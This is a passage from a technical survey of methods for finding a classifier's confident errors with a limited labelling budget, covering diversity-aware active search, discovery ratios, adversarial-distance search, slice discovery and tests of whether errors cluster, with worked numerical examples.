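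### Active search with diminishing returns

Nguyen and Garnett study active search, the problem of finding as many members of rare classes as possible with a limited number of labels. Their main utility function gives a class ln(1 + m) points when the search has found m of its members, so each further find adds less. The first adds 0.69 points, the second 0.41 and the tenth 0.10. A second white dog would therefore add almost 60% as much as the first, compared with 2% in the earlier coverage example. This scoring suits a user who wants some confirmation that a weakness is systematic.

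Their algorithm, diversity-aware active search (DAS), also looks beyond the next query:

1. For each candidate input, consider every class it might belong to.
2. For each class, update the estimates as if the oracle had given that answer.
3. Choose a batch of inputs that would use up the rest of the budget, and estimate the final utility.
4. Average the result over the possible classes, and query the candidate with the highest average.

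DAS can therefore choose informative queries that a greedy search skips because their immediate payoff is low. It estimates probabilities from each input's nearest neighbours instead of from fixed regions. It uses the smoothing formula above with λ = 1, but counts only labelled neighbours. In a search for confident errors, this would help with near-duplicates, because a miss would lower the estimates for the inputs closest to it without changing those for the rest of the region.

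In one test, DAS used 500 queries to look for nine kinds of active drug compounds among about 100,000 others. It averaged 23.4 points, against 19.1 for a greedy search that looks only one step ahead and 13.8 for a search that maximizes the total number of finds. DAS scored lower than the one-step search early on but overtook it later, so the benefit depends on having enough queries left after exploring. Random sampling was not among the baselines, but targets made up about 2% of the pool, so 500 random queries would find around ten. Even if those were split equally among the nine kinds, they would score only about 7 points.

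Searching for diversity reduced the number of targets found. DAS found 269 active compounds, while the search that maximized the total found 415. The difference was much smaller in a search for machine-learning papers from nine journals and conferences, at 434 against 459. The papers were easier to find because about 31% of the pool were targets. A searcher who wants variety may therefore find anywhere from a few percent to a third fewer targets, depending on how the targets are distributed.

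The main obstacle to using DAS for confident errors is that it requires the number of classes and an oracle that names the class of each find. With a classifier for many animals, the true labels would separate foxes from rabbits among the inputs wrongly labelled "cat". If the only classes are cats and dogs, every error in the pool has the true label "dog", so someone would have to define finer kinds, such as white dogs and dogs on light backgrounds, before the search began.

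Later work on rare categories still emphasizes variety. *Positive-First Most Ambiguous* (2026) studies searches in which a user labels ten items per round for up to 25 rounds. It uses class coverage as its main measure because the share of selected items that are relevant does not reflect how varied they are.

Spreading queries out does not guarantee better coverage, however. In the 2026 study of land-cover maps, Sharma and Motai compared two ways of choosing sites to inspect. Their method spreads sites over areas where several classifiers disagree, while stratified sampling forces one site into each part of the map. With 15 sites, stratified sampling's coverage of the errors was 0.7 to 26.6 percentage points lower. The budget also limited how many errors any choice of sites could cover. On the map with the finest detail, 80% of the sites that Sharma and Motai's method chose contained an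 error, but together they covered only 4% of the errors because the errors were scattered over many small clusters.

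## Searching for overconfidence

The bandit and coverage-based searches give credit for any error above the confidence threshold. Maurer and Bennette object that counting such errors can mislead, because even a good classifier makes some errors at any confidence below 100%. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 1,000 predictions at a confidence of 0.9. About 100 will be wrong, as that confidence implies, so a search that finds 30 of them has not revealed a defect. Bennette and colleagues add that finding errors at the expected rate is no more informative about a classifier's weaknesses than random sampling from the same range of confidence.

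The opposing view is that expected errors can still be harmful and worth finding. Lakkaraju and colleagues warn that undetected confident errors can be catastrophic in high-stakes settings. Suppose the 1,000 predictions are for scans that the classifier labels healthy. The hospital knows that about 100 of these patients are ill, but not which ones, and it can treat each one it finds. A plain count of errors is the right measure for that purpose. Maurer and Bennette instead consider a user who wants to judge the classifier and has already planned for the stated error rate.

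Even for that user, errors that match the expected number can reveal a defect, as when all 100 in the earlier example were white dogs labelled "cat". If 300 of the 900 real cats are also white, the classifier is wrong on 100 of the 400 white animals, or 25%, and right on the other 600 animals. It is calibrated on average but badly overconfident about white animals. Multicalibration, a stricter standard that *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies to language models, requires calibration within every group on a given list, even if the groups overlap. This classifier would fail that standard if white animals were on the list.

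### The standardized discovery ratio

Maurer and Bennette compare searches by the standardized discovery ratio:

ratio = errors found / sum of (1 − c) over all queried inputs,

where c is the classifier's confidence in each input. The sum is the number of errors that a calibrated classifier would be expected to make on those inputs. They adapted the ratio from the standardized mortality ratio in medical statistics, which compares the deaths in a group of patients with the number expected from their initial risk.

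In the example above, 100 queries at a confidence of 0.9 should find 10 errors. A search that queries only white animals finds about 25, so its ratio is 2.5. Random sampling from all 1,000 images finds about 10 and has a ratio of 1.

A ratio above 1 does not by itself show that a classifier is overconfident on average. Bennette and colleagues prove that if the expected ratio for a random sample is above 1, the classifier must be overconfident at some level of confidence. They note that the proof does not cover a targeted search, which chooses inputs because they look suspicious. The search among white animals reaches a ratio of 2.5 even though the classifier is calibrated at 0.9.

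The ratio also depends on where a search looks. In the table, the classifier's accuracy is always 10 percentage points below its confidence.

| Confidence | Accuracy | Ratio | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.55 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 3.0 | 20 |

The same overconfidence thus gives a much higher ratio at 0.95 than at 0.65, which puts most-uncertain search at a disadvantage. High ratios at high confidence are also more likely to occur by chance. With 50 queries at 0.95, a calibrated classifier is expected to make 2.5 errors, but about 10% of the time it makes five or more, which gives a ratio of at least 2. At 0.65, the same ratio would require 35 errors when 17.5 are expected, which practically never happens by chance.

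### The facility-location utility

To direct a search towards overconfidence, Maurer and Bennette also borrowed from the problem of choosing where to open facilities. Each error found is a facility, and the inputs in the candidate pool are the clients. The utility of a set S of found errors is

W = Σ_q log(1 / (1 − c_q)) − (1/n) × Σₓ min_q d(x, q),

where q runs over the errors in S, x runs over the n inputs in the pool, and d is the ordinary straight-line distance between their features. The first part is a reward for each error. The second is the average distance from the pool to the nearest found error.

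More surprising errors earn larger rewards. If the classifier is calibrated, finding an error at confidence c takes 1/(1 − c) queries on average, or 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. The reward is the natural logarithm of this number, 2.3 and 4.6 in these cases, so that the search does not spend a small budget on extremely rare errors. The utility does not require a confidence threshold, though the experiments kept one.

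At each step, the search estimates every input's chance of being an error and queries the input with the highest expected utility. It estimates these chances with a logistic regression on the features and the confidence c, and refits the regression after each answer. Until the answers include at least one error and one correct prediction, it uses 1 − c instead. The utility as printed depends on the distance to the nearest error found, so it is undefined until the search finds one, and any working version needs a substitute for that stage.

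The coverage utility also combines confidence with distance, but in a different way:

| | Coverage utility | Facility-location utility |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that counts | that of every input near a found error | that of the found errors only |
| Near-duplicate of a known error | adds very little | earns its full reward |
| Effect of distance | similarity fades at a rate set by the width σ | average distance, with no width to choose |
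| Inputs far from every error | add almost nothing | lower the utility the most |
| Chance of an error | error rate in a region, combined with a prior | logistic regression over the whole pool |

The first difference addresses Maurer and Bennette's complaint about the coverage utility. In the example from that discussion, an error at 0.66 with neighbours at 0.95 scored 25% higher than an error at 0.95 with neighbours at 0.70. The facility-location utility gives the first error a reward of 1.08 and the second a reward of 3.00.

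However, the new utility does little to discourage duplicates. Ten nearly identical errors at 0.95 confidence earn a total reward of 30, and only the distance term favors searching elsewhere. The size of that term depends on the units of the features, since doubling every distance doubles it. Maurer and Bennette suggest weighting the reward and the distance term separately in future work.

The logarithm also leaves some preference for inputs just above the threshold. If the classifier is calibrated, the expected reward of a query is (1 − c) × log(1/(1 − c)), which is 0.37 at a confidence of 0.65, 0.23 at 0.9 and 0.15 at 0.95. If the classifier is instead wrong on 10% of its predictions at 0.95, twice the rate its confidence implies, the expected reward there is 0.30, still less than for calibrated predictions at 0.65. Without the logarithm, the expected reward would be 1 for every calibrated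 input and 2 for these overconfident ones, so the search would favor the overconfident inputs. But a single chance error at 0.99 would then give as much reward as 35 errors at 0.65.

### Results on the four datasets

Maurer and Bennette used the same experiments to re-test the coverage utility and to compare the facility-location search with the bandit UUB, the coverage-based search and most-uncertain search. They did not include random sampling as a baseline.

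On the two sets of movie sentences, where the classifiers were most overconfident just above the threshold, all four searches had similar discovery ratios. The facility-location search typically had the best ratio on the Amazon reviews and the photographs, where the classifiers were most overconfident at higher confidence. On the photographs, its median ratio was 1.2 times that of the coverage-based search and 1.6 times those of the bandit and most-uncertain searches.

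Some of these gains may not be gains over random sampling. Random sampling draws from the whole range of confidence, so on the photographs it would reach the overconfident predictions sooner than most-uncertain search does, and might also have had a higher ratio.

The conference version of the paper also scores the searches by the facility-location utility. On both sets of movie sentences, most-uncertain search scored higher than the search designed for that utility. Maurer and Bennette attribute this to the overconfidence being among the sentences the classifier was least certain about, which is where most-uncertain search starts. That is a fair defence of the utility, but it gives a user no reason to prefer the more complicated search on such data. A user also doesn't know in advance where a classifier is overconfident. They acknowledge that their search learns slowly when the budget is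 small.

### Adversarial-distance search

Bennette and colleagues introduced adversarial-distance search in 2020 as a way to find signs of overconfidence in image classifiers using unlabelled inputs. It uses adversarial perturbations, small changes to an image that make a classifier change its prediction. Confident predictions normally take a larger change to flip than doubtful ones. If a small change flips a confident prediction, the classifier may have relied on a brittle cue, such as a light background, while the image also contains evidence for another class.

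The search works as follows:

1. For each image in the pool, find a small change that flips the classifier's label. The method for this, called the Boundary Attack, starts from a heavily altered image with a different label and moves it step by step towards the original, as long as the label stays different.
2. Measure the size of the change as the average difference per pixel.
3. Fit a smooth curve that predicts the size of the change from the classifier's confidence.
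4. Subtract the predicted size from the actual size. The result is the image's adversarial distance.
5. Query the images in order, from the lowest adversarial distance upward, until the budget runs out.

Suppose the curve predicts that an image at a confidence of 0.9 flips after a change of 4 units, and an image at 0.66 after 1 unit. An image at 0.9 that flips after 1 unit has an adversarial distance of −3, and an image at 0.66 that flips after half a unit has one of −0.5. The search queries the first image before the second, even though the second is easier to flip. Without the subtraction in step 4, the ranking would resemble that of most-uncertain search.

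This method assumes that, at equal confidence, wrong predictions are easier to flip than right ones. It does not need errors to cluster, because it forms no regions and measures no distances between different images. It also ignores the oracle's answers, so a user could request all the labels at once, but finding ten errors of the same kind does not help it find another.

Bennette and colleagues tested it on three sets of images, each with a planted weakness:

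- The cat and dog classifier had seen no black cats in training.
- A classifier that sorted faces into "male" and "female" had trained on colour photographs, but the test photographs were grey.
- A classifier that separated shoes from other footwear had trained for 75 rounds, where 25 would have been enough, so it fitted the training data too closely.

They used temperature scaling to calibrate each classifier on held-out data, so that the search would find more than the general overconfidence of neural networks. The baselines were random sampling, most-uncertain search, UUB and the coverage-based search. Each search made 50 queries in each of 1,000 random samples of the test data.

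Adversarial-distance search had the highest average discovery ratio on all three datasets. On the cats-and-dogs dataset, where the classifier was almost calibrated, its ratio was about 4 after 20 queries and still above 2 after 50, while the other searches stayed close to 1. On the faces dataset, the other searches reached almost 2 because the switch to grey photographs had made the classifier overconfident in general.

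The adversarial-distance search found more errors than random sampling, although both queried images with similar confidences, so its advantage did not come from choosing lower-confidence images. It found fewer errors than most-uncertain search, which queries images at much lower confidence.

Most of the benefit came early. If the ratio on the cats and dogs was 2.2 after 50 queries and the average confidence stayed the same throughout, the last 30 queries had a ratio of (2.2 × 50 − 4 × 20) / 30, or 1, meaning they found errors no faster than expected from the classifier's confidence. Bennette and colleagues therefore suggest using the early finds to start a search that does learn from the answers.

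They also measured spread, the average distance from each image in the pool to the nearest queried image. Spread was similar for all five methods, including the coverage-based search, which aims for variety. In a later paper they concluded that rewarding diversity may not matter much in practice. But spread includes the queries that found no error, so a search could query widely and still find all its errors in one place.

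### Beyond images

The Boundary Attack works only on images. Bennette, Dufek and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors*, replaced it with a method for any data with numerical features:

1. Generate 50,000 artificial inputs that cover the range of every feature, and record the classifier's confidence in the critical class for each.
2. Train a neural network on these records to imitate the classifier's confidence.
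3. Use the imitation to work out in which direction to change each real input, and move the input in small steps until the original classifier changes its label.

The rest of the search is the same as for images. The imitation is needed because an outsider cannot calculate these directions from a black box. This approach assumes the user can run the classifier as often as needed, which may be expensive if a vendor charges for each prediction.

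The tests used support vector machines, a type of classifier older than today's neural networks, each trained on data with a planted bias. Each search made 50 queries in a pool of 250 inputs, and results were averaged over 100 pools. The baselines were random sampling, UUB, the coverage-based search and the facility-location search, but not most-uncertain search.

| Data | Adversarial-distance search | Other searches |
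|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective sentences | ratio close to 1 | all below 1 |
| Nasal or oral speech sounds | quickly reached about 2 and stayed there | about 1, except that facility-location search later reached 2 |
| Two classes of yeast data | highest ratio, but falling | all above 1 |

The classifier for the sentences was hardly overconfident, if at all, so any search had little to find. Random sampling's ratio below 1 means the classifier was underconfident on the pool as a whole, and a ratio close to 1 is still an improvement on that. On the speech sounds, the facility-location search caught up once it had found some errors to learn from, which shows the benefit of learning from answers. Adversarial-distance search did not always find the most errors.

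Bennette and colleagues expect the imitation to work less well with more features. It was already less accurate on the sentences, which had only ten features after compression, than on the other two datasets. They also left out data with categories such as occupation or country, because it is not clear what counts as a small change to a category.

Reviewers asked whether the search would still work on classifiers trained to resist adversarial perturbations. *RAT* (Yan and Weng, 2025) later gave a partial answer by measuring the smallest change to an image that flips its predicted label, without adjusting for confidence. In an ordinary network, the median change was about five times as large for correct predictions as for errors. Training the network to resist perturbations multiplied the median by 3.7 for correct predictions and by 2.9 for errors.

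The measure separated errors from correct predictions about as well as before. Its AUROC, the probability that a random error ranks as more suspicious than a random correct prediction, fell from 0.829 to 0.825. A random ranking scores 0.5. But these figures cover errors at every confidence level, so they do not show how well the measure would find confident errors.

### Perturbation scores compared with confidence

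Other methods apply ordinary alterations to an image and check whether the prediction changes. *A3Rank* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes copies of each image using the same operations that developers applied to enlarge the training set, such as cropping and flipping. It ranks the image higher if the copies receive other labels. In one test, it ranked 50,000 small photographs with simulated weather effects, and its top 5,000 included 1,174 errors made with confidence above 0.7 and 270 above 0.9. DeepGini, which ranks images by uncertainty, found 84 above 0.7 and none above 0.9.

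That comparison puts uncertainty-based search at a disadvantage, because DeepGini started with the most uncertain images in the whole set. Most-uncertain search starts just above the threshold and would have found some of these errors. Random ranking was a baseline only for errors of all confidences, where A3Rank found 4.6 times as many errors as random ranking and DeepGini found 4.1 times as many.

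The published error rates still allow a rough comparison with random sampling for confident errors. Of the predictions above 0.7, 9.6% were wrong, so the set contained at most about 4,800 such errors, and a random tenth would include at most about 480. A3Rank found at least 2.4 times as many. Above 0.9, the same calculation gives up to 290 errors in a random tenth, and A3Rank found 270. It is therefore unclear whether A3Rank finds more errors than random sampling at very high confidence, especially as the paper does not report how many of the 5,000 images passed the threshold and needed a label.

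In October 2026, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, gave a mathematical reason for doubting such scores. A neural network computes a raw score for each class and converts these scores into confidences. A perturbation can flip the label only if

margin ≤ √2 × shift,

where the margin is the gap between the two highest raw scores and the shift is the length of the vector of changes in the scores. With two classes, the margin is 2.2 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.62 at 0.65. A flip therefore requires a shift of at least 1.55 in the first case and 0.44 in the second. The margin is already known from the unaltered image, so the perturbation adds information only if wrong predictions shift more than right ones at the same margin.

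On ordinary test images, the size of the shift hardly predicted errors at a fixed margin (AUROC 0.515). A score based on six mild alterations, including rotation, blur and noise, detected errors worse than plain confidence did in every family of models. For one group of image networks, its AUROC was 0.057 lower, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

This result challenges adversarial-distance search, which assumes that errors are easier to flip than correct predictions of equal confidence. But Kalita and Singh applied fixed, mild alterations, while the Boundary Attack looks for the smallest change that flips the prediction for each image. They found that perturbations did help when something, such as noise in the images, had made the confidence itself unreliable. The weaknesses planted in the tests of adversarial-distance search may have had a similar effect. Bennette and colleagues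 tested the search only on classifiers with planted weaknesses, so its advantage on ordinary data is unknown.

*What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) provides the clearest comparison at a fixed testing budget. It covers 44 image classifiers. The task was to predict which correctly labelled images a classifier would get wrong after they were displayed on a screen or printed, and then photographed. The paper's score is the classifier's average probability for the correct class over 18 artificially corrupted versions of the image. The table shows the share of failures found by testing the 20% of images that each method ranked as most at risk, under mild photographic conditions.

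| Ranking | Screen photographs | Print photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted versions | 67% | 45% |
| Natural changes, such as geometric shifts | 60% | 37% |
| Confidence in the original image | 58% | 36% |
| Random sampling | about 20% | about 20% |

The corrupted versions found about nine percentage points more of the failures than confidence did, but confidence alone provided most of the gain over random sampling. Results also depended on the type of alteration, and the natural changes were barely better than confidence. Under extreme conditions, the score had an AUROC of 0.512 on the print photographs, which is little better than chance.

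These failures differ from confident errors because the classifier was right about the original image and failed only on a later photograph of it, whether or not it was confident. Wei and colleagues also needed the true labels to select the images the classifier got right, whereas someone searching a candidate pool has no labels at the start. The test shows that perturbations can predict which correct answers are fragile. A search without labels would have to average the probability of the predicted class instead, and a white dog would then look safe if the classifier confidently called it a cat in every corrupted version.

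## Whether confident errors cluster and whether the features show it

Adversarial-distance search judges each input separately, but bandit and coverage-based searches use the errors they have found to predict where others are. Lakkaraju and colleagues state two assumptions behind this:

- Errors gather in certain parts of the input space instead of occurring at random.
- The available features can tell those parts apart, even though biased training data kept the classifier from using them.

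Both hold for the white dogs, which resemble one another and differ visibly from white cats.

Lakkaraju and colleagues argue that no algorithm could beat blind search if the features did not separate the errors from other inputs. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem of Wolpert and Macready (1997), which shows that all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Suppose a pool of N inputs contains M errors and every arrangement of them is equally likely. Whatever answers the oracle has given, the remaining errors are equally likely to be anywhere among the inputs not yet queried. The next query therefore has the same chance of finding an error whichever input the search picks, and B queries find B × M/N errors on average, as random sampling does.

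Real errors need not be arranged like this, because classifiers tend to treat similar inputs alike. Confidence also helps locate errors, so on a calibrated classifier, most-uncertain search beats random sampling even if the errors are scattered evenly across the other features.

### How the gain depends on the assumptions

If 1,000 inputs are split into ten regions of 100, and 100 of the inputs are errors, 100 random queries find 10 errors on average. A search by region might spend 20 queries on exploration, two in each region, and the other 80 in the two regions with the most errors. If those two regions hold 80 of the errors, 40% of their inputs are errors. Exploration finds 2 errors on average and the remaining queries find 80 × 0.4 = 32, for a total of 34.

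More generally, if the two richest regions hold a share s of the errors, their error concentration is s/2 and the search finds 2 + 40s errors.

| Share of errors in the two richest regions | Error concentration there | Errors found | Chance that two queries in a rich region both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (even spread) | 10% | 10 | 81% |
| 50% | 25% | 22 | 56% |
| 80% | 40% | 34 | 36% |
| 100% | 50% | 42 | 25% |

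The third column is calculated as if exploration always identifies the right regions, but the last column shows how easily it can fail. With 80% of the errors in two regions, two queries in a rich region both miss 36% of the time (0.6²), and the search overlooks both rich regions 13% of the time. If it divides the last 80 queries equally among the regions where it has found an error, or picks at random if it has found none, it finds about 26 errors on average instead of 34. A bandit can recover some of this loss because it keeps learning during those 80 queries.

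Poor features have the same effect as weak clustering. Suppose 80% of the errors belong to two groups, but the representation puts half of all inputs in a random region. Half of the inputs in each rich region then belong there, and 40% of them are errors. The other half are random inputs, of which 10% are errors. The region's error rate falls to 25%, and the search finds 22 errors. The searcher could not tell from the oracle's answers alone whether the errors were scattered or were clustered in a way the features failed to capture.

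Exploration can also suggest clusters that do not exist. If every region has 10% errors, the chance that at least one of the 20 exploratory queries finds an error is 88%. Searching further in the region where it was found is no less efficient than random sampling, but a user might mistake that region for a weak spot.

### Planted error groups

The founding experiments tested both assumptions under favourable conditions. Lakkaraju and colleagues limited their method to errors caused by systematic bias in the training data, and their datasets had missing subgroups or a change of domain. The low entropy of their regions shows that a search can isolate such errors, but not that an ordinary classifier's errors cluster in the same way. In the sentences that Bansal and Weld rebuilt, words defined the deleted groups and the search also used words to measure similarity, which favoured both assumptions.

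Even a bias deliberately built into a dataset can produce a region with few errors. In Waterbirds, a standard set of bird photographs, most land birds in the training data appear against land, so classifiers tend to do worse on land birds over water. Konforti and colleagues found that their classifier still got about 80% of those photographs right, so a search that isolated them perfectly would find an error in only about one query in five. In one group of errors, the classifier had also misjudged the bird as medium-sized, and nearly all medium-sized birds over a lake in this dataset are water birds.

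### Recovering known error groups

Slice-discovery methods, which look for such error groups, provide a further test. They usually start with the true label of every test input, so a search with a query budget is harder.

In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) tested four such methods on generated pictures of coloured shapes. They trained networks to report whether a picture contained a square, and planted one to three error groups in each network. For each group, they mislabelled every training picture that had a certain combination of features. They counted a group as recovered if a method returned sets of pictures that each came at least 80% from the group and together covered at least 80% of it. For photographs of everyday scenes, they lowered both thresholds to 50%.

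| Method | Groups recovered, generated pictures | Groups recovered, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |

On the photographs, even the best method missed more than half of the groups, despite the easier standard. All four methods did worse when a classifier had several error groups, and most did worse on rarer, more narrowly defined groups. They also often merged separate groups into one. A merged region is still a good place to search for a bandit that only counts errors, but it is less useful for learning what kinds of error exist. The baselines did not include random groupings.

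Plumb and colleagues also drew two-dimensional maps of several large image collections and looked for error groups known from earlier research. Several of the groups appeared as separate patches, but many were so small or oddly shaped that a standard clustering algorithm would probably miss them. Dividing the feature space into regions can therefore obscure a group that is visible in the features.

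*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) allows for groups of errors with irregular shapes. Its method links each input to its nearest neighbours, then looks for a set of inputs with high errors and many links to each other. On a benchmark with three kinds of planted weakness, between 47% and 61% of the ten highest-ranked images belonged to the planted group, compared with 36% to 53% for Domino. PlaneSpot, the best method in the tests by Plumb and colleagues, came last with 18% to 29%, so the ranking of methods depends heavily on the benchmark. The baselines did not include random selection. Yu and colleagues note that such tests can miss failure patterns that the dataset's annotations do not capture.

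Konforti and colleagues included plain k-means, which groups examples without using information about where the errors are. Several of the searches form their regions in a similar way, but also use the classifier's confidence. On the same kind of measure, k-means scored 5% to 21%, while their own method, CB-SLICE, which clusters only errors, scored 78% to 100%. This comparison also lacked a random baseline. A region can still help a search without closely matching an error group. If one kind of error makes up 2% of the pool and 20% of a region, queries in that region find it ten times as often as random queries from the whole pool.

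### Whether people can interpret the groups

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) studied naturally occurring errors. They trained a network to recognise objects in photographs, then ran Domino and PlaneSpot on the test images containing airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis or broccoli, one kind of object at a time. They took 20 groups of images from each algorithm and, as a baseline, made 20 groups of randomly chosen misclassified images. The algorithms' groups could also include images where the network had found the object. Fifteen computer science students looked at 20 images from each group they were given, with the errors marked, and described where the network seemed to fail, for example on "broccoli on pizza".

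The researchers gathered separate images to fit each description. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on images of that object in general. By this standard, 73% of the descriptions based on Domino's groups were correct, as were 49% of those based on PlaneSpot's groups and 35% of those based on random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

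This is some evidence that natural errors cluster, since looking at a few randomly chosen errors led people to a weak spot about a third of the time. But the study had no control in which people described random images regardless of whether the network was right, so it is unclear how often an arbitrary description would also identify a weak spot. The errors also came from all levels of confidence, not just high confidence.

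The students found the two algorithms' groups more coherent than the groups of random errors. On average, their descriptions fitted about 13 of the 20 images in the algorithms' groups, compared with 9 for the random errors. But descriptions that fitted more images were not more likely to be correct. Those that fitted at least 15 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of the algorithms' groups. The students also disagreed with each other. All three who viewed the same group gave matching descriptions for only 25% of the groups, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%.

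A coherent group of images can mislead the user because slice-discovery methods favour errors. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is right on 90% of images of zebras with people. A method could return only the other 10%, and the user would conclude that the classifier always fails on such images. A bandit that draws at random within a region largely avoids this problem because it also samples the correct predictions there.

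### Representations that reveal or hide groups

Errors with the same cause can look different. Zhang and colleagues describe two wrong answers from GPT-5, one placing Montreal north of London and the other placing Paris south of Ulaanbaatar. Both answers place the colder city farther north, but the questions have no city in common. A representation based on shared words might put the two errors far apart, while one based on meaning could put them close together.

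In experiments from November 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested how many labels it takes to recognise a group of online comments in a language model's representation. The comments came from a toxicity dataset. Some groups were defined by subject, such as comments about women or Christians, and others by readers' reactions, such as disagreement. The experiments compared the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B with features from a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses the activations so that only a few features are active at once. A few hundred labels were enough to recognise the groups about women and Christians accurately. For some of the reaction groups, accuracy barely improved with fewer than 1,000 labels.

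In the paper's comparison of query rules on the "disagree" group, rules that chose the comments whose membership was most uncertain beat both random sampling and rules that aimed for variety. The best combination reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of 12,504 labels, or 2%. A simpler classifier reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels (8%) on the autoencoder features, but on the raw activations it needed 3,500 (28%) to reach 81.0%. The range of 2% to 10% in the paper's abstract therefore applies only to the better combinations. Accuracy can also overstate how well a classifier identifies a group. If 80% of comments lie outside the group, a classifier that always answers "no" is right 80% of the time.

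These results support the assumption that features can separate groups that matter to people. However, people had defined those groups in advance, and the experiment did not test whether a toxicity classifier made more errors on them.

In *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* (2021), Han, Dong and Demartini objected that many errors may be scattered outside the regions a search selects. They proposed checking every confident prediction. For each photograph, their method lists the most similar photographs according to the classifier's features, then makes a second list using descriptions written by people. If the two lists differ greatly, the method flags the prediction as suspect.

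They trained a classifier on birds, zebras and trains, then tested it on photographs that also showed airplanes, giraffes and clocks. Their method found more confident errors than UUB and the coverage-based search. They did not compare it with random sampling, which would also have found many errors because 54% of the classifier's initial predictions were wrong.

The comparison does not show that scattered errors were the problem, because most of the errors were strongly clustered in three classes that were missing entirely. The new method also had far more human help, since five people had described every photograph and a description that mentions an airplane almost reveals the label. The coverage-based search had one advantage, which was that its choices improved the classifier more when the researchers added up to 500 of the selected images to the training data, because they covered the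 missing classes more evenly.

Coverage works less well when the representation does not show the relevant groups. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (Bai and Zhi, October 2026) demonstrated this for the related task of selecting training data. One of the paper's selection rules has the same form as the coverage utility. On three image collections with about 100 classes each, that rule raised accuracy by 8 to 20 percentage points over random selection.

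On Waterbirds, the features grouped the photographs mainly by background instead of by the four combinations of bird and background. Even with 100 choices, the rule covered only about two of the four combinations. With 20 choices, accuracy on the worst combination was 21% to 23% for the coverage methods, compared with 36% for random selection and 67% for a selection balanced across the true combinations.

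In another test, 30% of the pool consisted of corrupted examples with unusual features and random labels. These outliers made up 97% to 99% of the examples the coverage methods chose. The resulting classifiers were right about 1% of the time, no better than guessing among 100 classes, compared with 16% for random selection. Removing the less typical half of the pool before applying the coverage rule raised accuracy to 39%.

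A search for confident errors differs because it can use the oracle's answers to avoid outliers that the classifier gets right. But the classifier is likely to misread many corrupted images, and any it misreads confidently count as errors. The coverage utility gives few points to an isolated error, but this may not be enough to keep the search away from corrupted images, since one of the rules that failed in this test also favours examples with many similar neighbours.

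### Recurring failures of language models

Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues argued in *The Architecture of Errors* (May 2026) that a few recurring patterns account for most of language models' failures within a fixed application, such as contract review. They based this on other researchers' classifications of errors. One sorted the failures of 83 models on 35 datasets into 17 categories. In another, two types of error, AssertionError and NameError, made up 86% of failures on a set of short programming tasks.

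These categories describe what went wrong, not which inputs cause errors. An AssertionError usually means that a program ran but failed a test, which can happen on almost any task, so knowing that such errors are common would not help a search choose its next query.

The number of categories also depends on how finely people divide the errors. Li and colleagues counted 538 kinds of failure in one set of coding sessions. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge this and present the small catalogue as an assumption. They also assume that the number of known patterns grows at most with the logarithm of the number of failures observed. If growth follows that limit, finding five more patterns takes about 15 times as many failures. They note that nobody has yet published such a discovery curve for language-model errors. For open-ended use, they conclude instead that no finite list of fixes can cover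 every new kind of failure.

A more direct test compares error rates between different kinds of input and allows for chance. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, developed a procedure for this called JANUS:

1. List yes-or-no properties of the questions, such as whether a question is long.
2. For each property, calculate the difference in error rate between questions that have it and questions that do not.
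3. Shuffle the yes-or-no labels to see how large a difference can arise by chance, and keep only the properties that clearly exceed this.
4. Check the remaining properties on a separate set of questions. The difference must point the same way and be at least 10 percentage points.

The researchers applied JANUS to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. In a task of their own design, the model had to find a code in a set of linked tables. Its error rate was 65% when getting from a project to its code took three lookups and 7.5% when it took one. JANUS confirmed six patterns, five of which involved the longer chains of lookups. On samples of 150 and 115 questions from two public benchmarks, JANUS confirmed none of the 48 properties tested.

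The benchmark errors may still have clustered. In simulations with samples of these sizes, JANUS detected a real difference of 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. For JANUS to detect a difference 80% of the time, the difference had to be about 37 points with 150 or 160 questions and 47 points with 115. The rich and poor regions in the earlier calculation differ by 37.5 points, so even clustering that would more than triple the yield of a search could be hard to confirm from 150 labels. A search can benefit from a rich region before there is enough evidence to report a pattern, but a user who wants to describe the classifier's weaknesses needs to check the pattern on fresh inputs.

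## Searching for failures of language models and autonomous systems

Testers of language models and robots can produce new inputs at will, by having another model write questions or by setting up scenes in a simulator. Because the pool of candidates is unlimited, nobody can tell what share of all errors a search has found, and even random sampling requires deciding what to sample from. The oracle also changes, often to a program or another language model, which makes it practical to label thousands of inputs but adds labeling mistakes. Most of these studies count every failure regardless of the model's confidence, so their results are only indirect evidence about confident errors.

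### Topics as arms

The region-based bandit applies most directly to a search for hard topics. *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (Xu, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to split broad fields such as law and business into about 3,000 narrow topics, and treats each topic as an arm. Each query retrieves a text on the topic through a web search. Three systems then translate the text into four languages, and a language model scores the translations. The text's difficulty is 100 minus the average score. The search aims to identify the ten hardest topics, so a bad translation counts only as evidence about its topic's difficulty.

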